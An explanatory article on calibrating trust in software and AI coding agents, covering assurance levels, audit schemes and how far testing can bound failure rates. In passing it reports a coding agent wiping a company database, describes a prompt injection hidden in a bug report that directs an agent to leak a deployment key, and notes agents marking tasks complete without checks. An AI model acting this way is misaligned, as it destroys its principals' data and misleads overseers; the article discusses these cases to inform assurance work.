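# Calibrating trust in unverified software and AI agents

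## What does it mean to trust code or an agent you cannot fully verify?

Nearly all software goes into use before anyone has shown that it always does what its makers intended. People rely on it anyway because it has worked so far, they know who wrote it, or it passed some tests. Calibrating trust means matching that reliance to the evidence, with more checking when the evidence is weaker and a failure would do more harm. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (a system trained to generate text, including code) to choose and carry out actions such as running commands or sending messages.

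A developer who uses a small open-source library to decompress files in a photo viewer or backup service relies on it for more than correct output. The library must not crash on a damaged file, fill the disk, or write outside its own memory, a flaw attackers commonly exploit to take over a machine. The developer also trusts that the volunteers who wrote the library were careful and that the download matches what they published.

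Suppose a coding agent can edit a company's repository, the shared store of its source code. An engineer types "fix the failing login test", and the agent reads files, changes some of them, runs the tests and submits the result. The company relies on the agent to understand what the engineer wants, leave unrelated code alone, and keep passwords out of its messages. A mistake can happen so fast that people have little time to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

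A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Verification is any method of gathering evidence that the program meets its specification, including testing and reading the code. The strongest kind is a formal proof, a computer-checked mathematical argument that a model of the program meets its specification on every input covered. Most everyday verification is much less rigorous. In the practitioner survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents reported always or often verifying AI-generated code, but more of them relied on manual review (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%).

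Every check depends on something unchecked. A test result for the library depends on the compiler that turned its source code into machine instructions, and on the operating system and processor that run them. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, limits the term to the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A broader definition is more useful here. It includes everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For the library, this includes the compiler, which can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out. For the agent, it includes the service that runs the model.

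### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A developer who adopts the decompression library after reading a competent audit has justified trust, even if the auditors missed a bug. A developer who adopts it because the project has a nice logo has unjustified trust, even if the library turns out to be trustworthy. Many philosophers would call both attitudes reliance rather than trust, because software, like an alarm clock, can disappoint its users but cannot betray them.

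Engineers mean less by "trust". *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, defines it as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

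Trust in code or an agent is calibrated when it matches how often that code or agent behaves as required. If a reviewer gives each of 100 patches from a coding agent a 95% chance of being sound, and about 95 turn out sound, the reviewer is calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough to be useful, because the reviewer may be giving every patch the same 95% and have no idea which five are bad. Lee and See separately define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

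Over-trust is confidence that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

A recent case of under-trust comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on almost every phone and computer. AI-written vulnerability reports, mostly junk, flooded the project during 2025, and it ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports improved from March. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), 15–16% of them proved to be real vulnerabilities, at or above the level before AI tools arrived, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Yet people kept urging Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, to dismiss anything an AI had helped to find. Stenberg replies in *ignore the slop*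 (2026) that discarding a proven vulnerability because of the tool that found it leaves curl's users exposed.

Blanket acceptance would also have been wrong. When someone ran Anthropic's Mythos model over curl's code, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent some hours reviewing them and judged only one to be a real vulnerability. According to Stenberg, AI tools often demonstrate a flaw well but are still poor at judging whether it is a security problem and how serious it is. Trust should therefore be tied to a specific task rather than to "the AI" as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of trust as "A trusts B to do X", and people tend to leave out the X.

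According to automation research recounted in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) shows how easily trust can have another cause. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels, which gave the author's rank as junior or principal and stated whether the author had used AI. The AI label did not bias the reviews, but the seniority label did, even though random assignment meant it carried no information about the code.

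### Why complete verification is rarely available

Part of the obstacle is mathematical. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. For example, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program ever deletes a file. Given any program P that only calculates, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes, so the checker could also be used to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

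Rice's theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, such as the decompression library. A tool can also err in only one direction, for instance by rejecting some safe programs so that it never passes an unsafe one. And since real computers have finite memory, one could in principle list every state they can reach, but in practice there are far too many. A one-kilobyte file alone can take 2 to the power 8,192 different forms, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

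Programs are also long. In May 2026 curl had 176,000 lines of C, or 660,000 words, which Stenberg notes is 12% more than the English *War and Peace*. The project had for years used code analysers, outside audits and fuzzing (running a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes), but it had still published 188 vulnerabilities. With systems of that size, people have usually relied on social evidence, such as a known author, a careful reviewer, or decades in service without much change. *Getting Confidence in (Agentic) Code* (2026), a set of UCSD course notes, points out that agents have weakened that evidence. In 2020 a codebase of a million lines implied a great deal of human attention. An agent can now generate one in days, so confidence in it can come only from the quality of the checks that somebody runs against it.

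Those checks need a specification, and usually nobody has written a complete one. Even the decompression library, which looks like an easy case, needs two. The first is that D(C(x)) = x for every file x, where C compresses and D decompresses. This covers only files that the compressor produced, so it places no limit on what D does with a file that an attacker writes by hand. The second is that for every string of bytes y, D must stop, stay within its own memory and below a fixed output size, and return either data or an error. The size limit is needed because a file of a few megabytes can correctly decompress into several gigabytes of zeros.

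The library's failure rate on ordinary files is also no guide to its failure rate under attack. If it mishandles one file in a quadrillion, ordinary users will probably never encounter the fault, and years without failures will look like strong evidence of reliability. But an attacker who finds that one file can send it to every server that runs the library.

### Why an agent is harder than a program

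The library's requirements fit in a few lines of mathematics, whereas the coding agent is told to "fix the failing login test", an instruction it could satisfy literally by deleting the test. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that ordinary task descriptions are chronically under-specified, and that stray text such as a "TODO" comment in the code measurably changes what a model produces. Teams try to fill the gap with standing instruction files that the agent loads each time, but in an analysis of 238 such files that the paper summarises, over 99% had at least one flaw in how they were written.

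When much of the specification stays in the engineer's head, only that engineer can check the code, and only if they understand it. Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later showed a subtle bug. Most programmers have accepted buggy human code too, so the more troubling result is that 93.1% agreed an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not afterwards explain. Such a developer can see that a login test passes but can judge little else about the code.

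An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run. The decompression library does the same thing each time it is given the same file and settings, so a developer can reproduce a failure, fix it and confirm the fix. But a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, and each step an agent takes changes the situation in which it chooses the next. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier work on safety that nobody can assure such systems in the yes-or-no terms of classical engineering. A tester can instead report a rate, such as the agent leaving unrelated files alone in 997 of 1,000 trial runs.

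Even that rate was measured only under the trial's conditions and may differ under others. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as consistent behaviour across similar prompts, environments and code changes, and finds that discussions of trust in coding agents examine it less than correctness or transparency.

A company can keep one version of a library for ten years, and all its past tests still apply to the same code. But the model behind an agent usually runs on a provider's servers, and the provider replaces it every few months. Evidence about the old model is at best a hint about the new one. The curl reports went from mostly junk to mostly useful within weeks, though the project had also stopped paying for reports and changed the platform that received them, which may account for some of the improvement. Stenberg's informal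 poll of other open-source projects found the same trend, which suggests that the tools had improved. A maintainer's opinion of AI reports that was fair in January was too harsh by April. Models can also get worse at a particular job, so relying on old evidence can lead to too much trust as well.

### How much confidence is enough

Users who waited for certainty would use almost nothing, so they have to decide what chance of failure they can accept. Let B be the benefit from using a library or an agent, L the loss if it fails, and q the chance that it fails. If the user keeps the benefit either way, the expected gain is B − qL, which is positive when q is below B/L. With a benefit of $1,000 and a possible loss of $1,000,000, using it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

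In his 1981–82 lecture *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman derived nearly the same rule for trust between people by treating trust as a bet. A person should place trust when the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Coleman counts the gain only if the trust proves deserved, so the highest acceptable chance of failure is B/(B + L) instead of B/L. For the figures above, that is 0.0999% instead of 0.1%, which is too small a difference to measure, but the difference matters when B and L are closer in size. If they are equal, Coleman's rule allows a failure chance of up to 50%, while B/L allows anything short of certain failure.

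In one of Coleman's examples, a London banker committed £200,000 within minutes on the strength of a telephone call, and described the decision as an equation whose one unknown was whether it would work out. With software, too, the failure rate q is usually unknown, but the rule still helps a team decide whether to gather more evidence about it. Suppose the team's best guess is that an agent fails on 0.5% of tasks. If the threshold is 10%, another week of testing is unlikely to change the decision to use the agent. If the threshold is 0.1%, the team would reject the agent based on its current guess, but better evidence might reverse that decision.

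All three quantities have to refer to the same unit, whether one task or one year. An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks, independently each time, has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand tasks. The benefits also add up over those thousand tasks, so on average the calculation comes out the same. But the rule assumes, as Coleman says, that the person is not averse to risk. A company that could not survive losing a million dollars should demand a lower q than the formula gives. So should anyone whose failures mostly harm other people, unless L already includes those people's losses.

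L depends heavily on context. V and colleagues break the impact of a failure into its severity, how easily people can detect it, and how easily the system can recover. They apply this to a single patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, they may catch a mistake. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle error may go unnoticed until the product breaks, so this case calls for much stronger evidence.

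The decompression library shows the same spread if its benefit is held at 1,000 dollars. In a hobbyist's photo viewer, where a crash might destroy 10,000 dollars' worth of pictures, a failure chance of up to 10% is tolerable. In a backup service that could lose a billion dollars' worth of records, the limit is one in a million. An architect of driver-assistance systems interviewed by Bosch and colleagues aims for a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour, or about one failure in 11,400 years of continuous driving. A single standard for the photo viewer and the car would either be so strict that the viewer was never released or so loose that the car killed people. Industries that face this range of stakes grade their evidence into named assurance levels instead of setting a single pass mark.

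## How are levels of confidence defined?

An assurance level is a grade for how much evidence, and what kind, supports a claim about a system. Most schemes use a letter or a small number, so the grades look alike, but they measure different things. Some depend on how much harm a failure would do, others on how much effort people spent checking, and others on what evidence the checking produced. The decompression library could have the top grade for harm because it runs in an aircraft's flight controls, but the bottom grade for effort because nobody has examined it for more than an afternoon.

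### Levels based on harm

Avionics engineers assign software a level before anyone writes it, based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The level determines how much checking the software needs under DO-178C, the standard that developers normally follow to get software approved for commercial aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools, lists the five levels as follows.

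| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show about the software or the way the team built it. Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 2*, gives the example of ensuring that each high-level requirement is accurate, unambiguous and consistent with the others. Only two objectives separate Level A from Level B: a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, and a check on any machine code that the compiler added and nobody can trace back to the source.

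IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, also bases its levels on harm. Engineers estimate the risk from a hazard and decide how far a safety function must reduce it. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each SIL has a target failure rate.

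| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for a function in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The driver-assistance architect aims for a rate of 10^-8 per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware from how often similar components break. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, which are present from the start, rather than because it wears out. So for software the standard lists techniques to use at each SIL, and it recommends formal methods most strongly at SIL 4. A supplier that advertises SIL 3 software is claiming to have followed the SIL 3 list, not necessarily to have measured how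 often the software fails.

A grade based on harm depends on where the software runs. The same decompression library would be Level E in a cabin entertainment system, where it would need no evidence, and Level A in the flight controls, where it would need evidence for 71 objectives. The grade's accuracy also depends on how well the engineers estimate what a failure could do.

### Levels based on effort

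Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The vendor lists the product's security functions in a document called a "security target", and an independent laboratory checks the product against it. The level determines how deeply the laboratory examines the product and how capable an attacker the product must withstand.

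| Level | Name | What the evaluator does beyond the level below | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests the product against its interface description and manuals, and looks up publicly known flaws | Not stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Studies the basic design, spot-checks the developer's test results and analyses possible flaws | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Checks for fuller test coverage and for controls on the development environment | Basic |
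| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Examines the detailed design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Examines semi-formal design descriptions and the structure of the code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Examines a formal model of selected security policies and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Examines a formal presentation of the design and confirms all the developer's test results | High |

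A semi-formal description uses a notation that has fixed rules but lacks the full mathematical definitions that a proof needs. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the same seven levels.

The scale is designed to balance assurance against cost. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor can probably afford for an existing product. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function suited to extensive formal analysis. The decompression library might qualify, but a coding agent that acts on any English sentence would not.

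A product can earn a high EAL for a modest claim. If the library's vendor writes a security target that covers only error logging, the laboratory could award EAL4 without checking whether a malicious file can make the library write outside its memory. A buyer who reads only "EAL4" learns how rigorous the evaluation was, but not which security properties it covered.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) along similar lines for developers of the most capable AI models. An outside auditor examines the whole company, including models it uses only internally, with more time and access at each higher level.

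| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
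| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues give very rough cost estimates of $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but thought they could become so during 2027 with enough investment.

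An AAL is the auditor's level of confidence in a conclusion, which may be unfavorable. For example, an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A business that hears its coding agent's model comes from an "AAL-3 company" should therefore ask what the auditors concluded. Even if the conclusion was favorable, the audit would not have covered how the agent is set up in the business's own repository.

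### Levels based on evidence

Several schemes from 2026 grade AI agents or their add-ons by the evidence about them. Two cover skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job, such as publishing a software release. An active skill can steer everything the agent does, so a malicious one is as dangerous as malicious code.

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) gives each skill one of four levels and ties each level to a permission. The runtime, the program that carries out the agent's requests, separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. For example, it can undo a file edit that it holds in a buffer, but it cannot unsend an email. Reversible actions go ahead whatever the skill's level, but the level determines whether irreversible ones do.

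| Value | Evidence | How the runtime handles irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Asks a person every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it does only what its manifest lists | Approves listed actions automatically; may ask a person about others |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | As for declared, but also compares the skill's actions with the audit log and ends the session if they do not match |
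| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for tested |

The skill gains most of its freedom at the "declared" level, where the evidence is one person's professional reputation. Proving it formally gives it no more freedom than testing it does, and Metere calls the "formal" level aspirational for now. A company that adopts the scheme should therefore be most careful about whom it authorises to sign.

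Metere chose four fixed values over a continuous score because an agent might argue for repeated small increases in a score. Fixed values require a definite decision that others can audit and revoke. The operator makes this decision before the session starts, and the agent cannot raise a skill's value during the session.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, does use a score. The tool SkillFortify gives a skill four marks between 0 and 1: P for the author's identity and signature, B for the results of automated code analysis, C for community use and review, and H for its history of security problems. With the default weights, the score is

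T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H.

A score below 0.25 gives level L0 ("unsigned"). Level L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75.

A skill can reach a level without the verification that the level's name describes. For example, a skill that depends on no others and has full marks for its author, community and history gets 0.7 from those three. It needs only 0.05 more to reach L3, "formally verified", and a code analysis mark of 0.17 is enough, on a scale from 0 for critical violations to 1 for no findings. Bhardwaj's description of L3 says that such a skill passes formal analysis, but the formula does not enforce this. Similarly, an anonymous new skill with no users and a perfect code analysis scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if having no past incidents counts as a clean history. That score is enough for the "community verified" level.

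The score can also change when a skill's code has not. SkillFortify multiplies a skill's score by the lowest score among the other skills it depends on, so a skill at 0.85 that relies on another at 0.85 ends up at 0.72, below L3. It also lowers the score by about 1% for each day without an update. A skill with a perfect score therefore loses its "formally verified" label after 29 days, even though any proof about its code is as valid as before. This decay makes sense as a warning about neglected software, but less so for a label that names a kind of evidence.

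Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, combine a score with fixed requirements. They grade one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". Assessors rate 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets or limiting how long a run can last, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They separately record how they know, and each kind of evidence earns a credit:

| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
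| Could not be assessed | 0 |
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or independent tests | 1.00 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit. For example, a strong approval step that assessors know only from the manual scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. The scheme averages these scores, giving more weight to capabilities whose absence could do more harm, and converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100. Every 12.5 points adds one stripe.

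The fixed requirements, called gates, can then hold the agent below the level its score has earned. An agent gets at most one stripe if any of six safety capabilities, such as controlling consequential actions or isolating the code it runs, is less than adequate. It gets at most two if assessors have only read about the safety behaviours or seen them in code. To go higher, the agent must show them in runs, repeating every scenario at least five times without a failure. For instance, it must withstand at least 20 prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The seventh stripe requires tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor.

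In their first trial, Naik and colleagues graded 30 public agent projects from code and documentation alone, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were undecided because the language models used as judges did not have the files needed to grade them.

### Levels that grant autonomy

An autonomy level defines what an agent may do and what evidence is required to allow it. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five such levels for coding agents, based on a tamper-evident record of what the agent did. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and at L1 it edits files under human approval. At L2 it works without approval of each step, and a person reviews only the work that lacks proof or has conflicting evidence. At L3 several agents can build on each other's work, and at L4 they merge and deploy code unattended.

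To reach L2, every claim that a task is complete must be backed by a check or carry a warning that it was not checked. The share of code changes that end without a check must be below a set target, and the stored records must contain no passwords or other credentials. At L4, each piece of work also needs a signed record of its origin, and completed tasks must pass a test of correctness. If a measure gets worse than its threshold, perhaps because the provider has replaced the model, the agent automatically drops to a lower level.

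Khan and K S measured how far current practice is from these gates in 45 real sessions with a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code had no check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, only 136 (42%) had a check in between, compared with their proposed L3 target of 95%. The sessions all came from one developer, so other teams' figures may differ. The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failing test counts as proof. Khan and K S list this as the first thing to fix, and until it is fixed, a company should not use the measure to grant L2.

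Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, use four autonomy levels: suggest, plan, execute and delegate. At each higher level, an agent must face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark. The result is approval, conditional approval or rejection. They note that enterprise agents have no standard comparable to DO-178C. Each scheme has its own vocabulary, so "L2" has several meanings. For Tuan and Sanyal it is an agent that acts within limits, for Khan and K S it is an agent that edits code without step-by-step approval, and for Bhardwaj it is a skill with a middling score.

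### One coding agent, two grades

Suppose the company's coding agent has a limit on how long it can run, reports its errors, executes commands in an isolated container, and needs an engineer's approval to publish code. The company has confirmed all this by reading the configuration. The agent ran the relevant tests after its final edit in each of its last 500 tasks, and no password appeared in the records.

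Under Soei, this agent qualifies for L2, so it can work without someone approving each step. Under AgentStripes, it gets at most two of seven stripes, because nobody has shown that its safety behaviours hold up in runs designed to break them. For example, an attacker might write a bug report that tells the agent to copy the company's deployment key into a public file. The 20 injection tests in AgentStripes check how the agent responds to this kind of attack, which 500 ordinary tasks provide almost no evidence about.

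The schemes can also disagree the other way. An agent might withstand every attack in a published test suite but return a quarter of its changes without running a test. It could still earn five stripes, because AgentStripes' capability for checking outcomes affects only the score and is not a gate. Under Soei, it would probably stay at L1.

AgentStripes and Soei also differ in what happens when the provider replaces the model. AgentStripes ratings that depend on runs with the old model lapse at once, so a five-stripe agent drops to at most two stripes until someone repeats the tests. Under Soei, an agent keeps its level until its measurements get worse, so some bad work may get through first.

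Soei's measures cover the more likely failures when an agent reads only files written by the company's engineers, whose changes other engineers review. Once the agent reads bug reports from strangers, the company should not give it L2 freedom just because it has a good record on ordinary tasks.

### Is a level a probability?

Developing software to a given DO-178C level does not assign it a failure rate, though people easily read a level that way, especially when a number appears beside it. Rapita Systems, for example, lists a failure rate of 10^-9 beside Level A and 10^-7 beside Level B. These rates are limits on failures of the aircraft system, and backup equipment also affects how often that system fails. Level A has two more objectives and 12 more independent checks than Level B, and it would be surprising if these cut software failures to a hundredth.

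A user who knows that the library has EAL4, or that the agent has two stripes, still does not know whether its chance of failure is below B/L, the highest that the stakes allow. The papers on the newer schemes acknowledge this. Khan and K S say that their trust value is not a probability that the code is correct. Naik and colleagues call their evidence credits uncalibrated and say that a credit is not the probability that a rating holds. The credits only rank kinds of evidence.

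Arithmetic on numbers that only express an order can give arbitrary results. For example, an agent with a strong safeguard that assessors know only from documentation earns 0.50, while an agent with an adequate safeguard that they have found in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. If the credit for documentation is lowered from 0.50 to 0.40, documentation still counts as weaker evidence than code, but the first agent now earns 0.40 and falls behind the second, even though assessors have learned nothing new about either agent.

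Many useful rules only need the kinds of evidence to be ranked. For example, a gate that limits an agent to the level of its weakest safety evidence gives the same result whatever numbers represent the kinds of evidence, as long as the numbers preserve the ranking. When Naik and colleagues varied the weights, credits and similar settings together in the trial of AgentStripes, the level implied by the score alone changed for a median of 9 of the 30 projects, but the final level, after the gates, changed for at most one.

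A company can therefore write a rule such as "no agent with fewer than three stripes may publish code" without knowing any probabilities. Engineers in different teams can apply the rule the same way, and an auditor can check whether they did. If the rule relied on a vague sense of confidence instead, a manager in a hurry could easily justify an exception.

Levels of confidence work only if different judges assign the same level to the same project. When a new panel of judges graded the 30 projects on the same evidence, 27 levels stayed the same. In a comparison where the selection of files had usually changed as well, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A developer who can choose which files the judges see may therefore be able to influence the level.

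Consistency is also not enough for the company to choose a minimum level. Requiring three stripes may be far too strict for an agent that corrects spelling in manuals and far too lax for one that changes payment code. To choose a sensible minimum, the company needs at least a rough idea of how often agents at each level fail, and that has to come from counting failures. Until someone has counted them, the company can reasonably use levels to decide which agents need more checking first, but a level is a poor substitute for q in a calculation of expected loss.

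### Have higher levels meant fewer failures?

Aviation has the longest record, and it is good. In his 2016 lecture, Rushby said that no aircraft incident had resulted from a mistake in implementing the software, though several had resulted from faulty requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that pattern. The flight-control software pushed the nose down as its requirements specified, but it relied on a single sensor that was giving false readings.

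This record is evidence for the whole system of aviation safety, including cautious engineers, backup equipment and investigation of every accident, but it is much weaker evidence for the levels themselves. *Explicate '78*, a paper on the reasoning behind DO-178C, notes that the standard does not directly explain how its objectives together justify confidence in safety. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, warned that growing interaction between aircraft systems poses new challenges for certification, so a good record with older designs may not carry over.

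Few studies compare the levels directly, and the best-known one found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. In it, Andy German reported on software written under the earlier standard DO-178B that had been checked with static analysis, which examines code without running it. An anomaly is not necessarily a dangerous fault, but if the extra work at Level A had made the code much cleaner, the analysis should have shown some difference.

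In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, a team leader from Lloyd's Register described what appears to be the same project. He wrote that most of the software had not been through the full DO-178B verification process. He had personally analysed the worst C program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines and did not match its own design. If most of the code never received the checks its level called for, the comparison is weak evidence of whether those checks work. It does show that software can be assigned a level without having received the checks required for that level.

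Even a careful comparison between levels would be hard to interpret. Engineers reserve Level A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so they have good reason to keep those functions simple and add backups. Fewer failures at Level A could come from the design rather than the extra checking. A laboratory that looks harder also finds more faults, so a product with a higher level may have a longer list of known flaws than one that nobody has examined.

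The agent schemes are too new to have a track record, but researchers can still design a fair test of them. Naik and colleagues propose to attack agents that have the same score, some of which a safety gate has held back and some of which it has passed, and compare how often they break the rules. They would count the gate as useful if the held-back agents broke the rules more often by at least 10 percentage points. They have not yet run the study.

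## How much confidence can testing give?

Before release, a company can only check whether its coding agent fails less often than the limit B/L by counting failures in tests. If every test passes, the observed failure rate is zero. The true rate is probably higher, and a short calculation shows how much higher it could be.

### The limit from a clean run

Let p be the chance that a program fails on one test. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its chance falls below 5%, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

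p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A program with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such runs of n tests. Beyond a few dozen tests, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

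| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Small numbers of tests limit how much confidence a grading scheme can give. AgentStripes, for example, requires an agent to repeat each safety scenario at least five times without a failure. An agent that passes five runs might still fail that scenario 45% of the time. If it withstands 20 prompt injections, up to 14% of similar injections might still succeed.

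Tests are still useful after one failure, but the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs roughly 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. An agent that leaves unrelated files alone in 997 of 1,000 runs has an observed failure rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could be nearly 0.8%. The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good has less than 95% confidence in them. If a developer repairs a fault, the count has to start again because the program has changed.

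How long testing takes depends on what is being tested. For the hobbyist's photo viewer, where a 10% chance of failure was tolerable, 29 files are enough to test the decompression library. The backup service needed a failure rate below one in a million, which requires three million test files, but at a hundredth of a second each, they take only about eight hours. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each result from the coding agent, 3,000 tasks take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to establish only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

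### Failure rates too low to test for

Some safety standards require fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour. To show this by the same formula, a tester would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter target, a 10^-9 chance that the software fails during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target fails once in 10^10 hours on average, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. A single failure is also too few for a good estimate, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

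Testers could also measure how fast a program improves as developers repair its faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. They assumed that each further repair would cut the rate by the same factor. The program would then need 23 repairs to meet the flight target, and testers would need an expected 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault alone.

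Testing takes less time if a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in tests. If a program receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.1 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Flight controls already receive ten or more inputs a second in use, so this approach saves little time for them.

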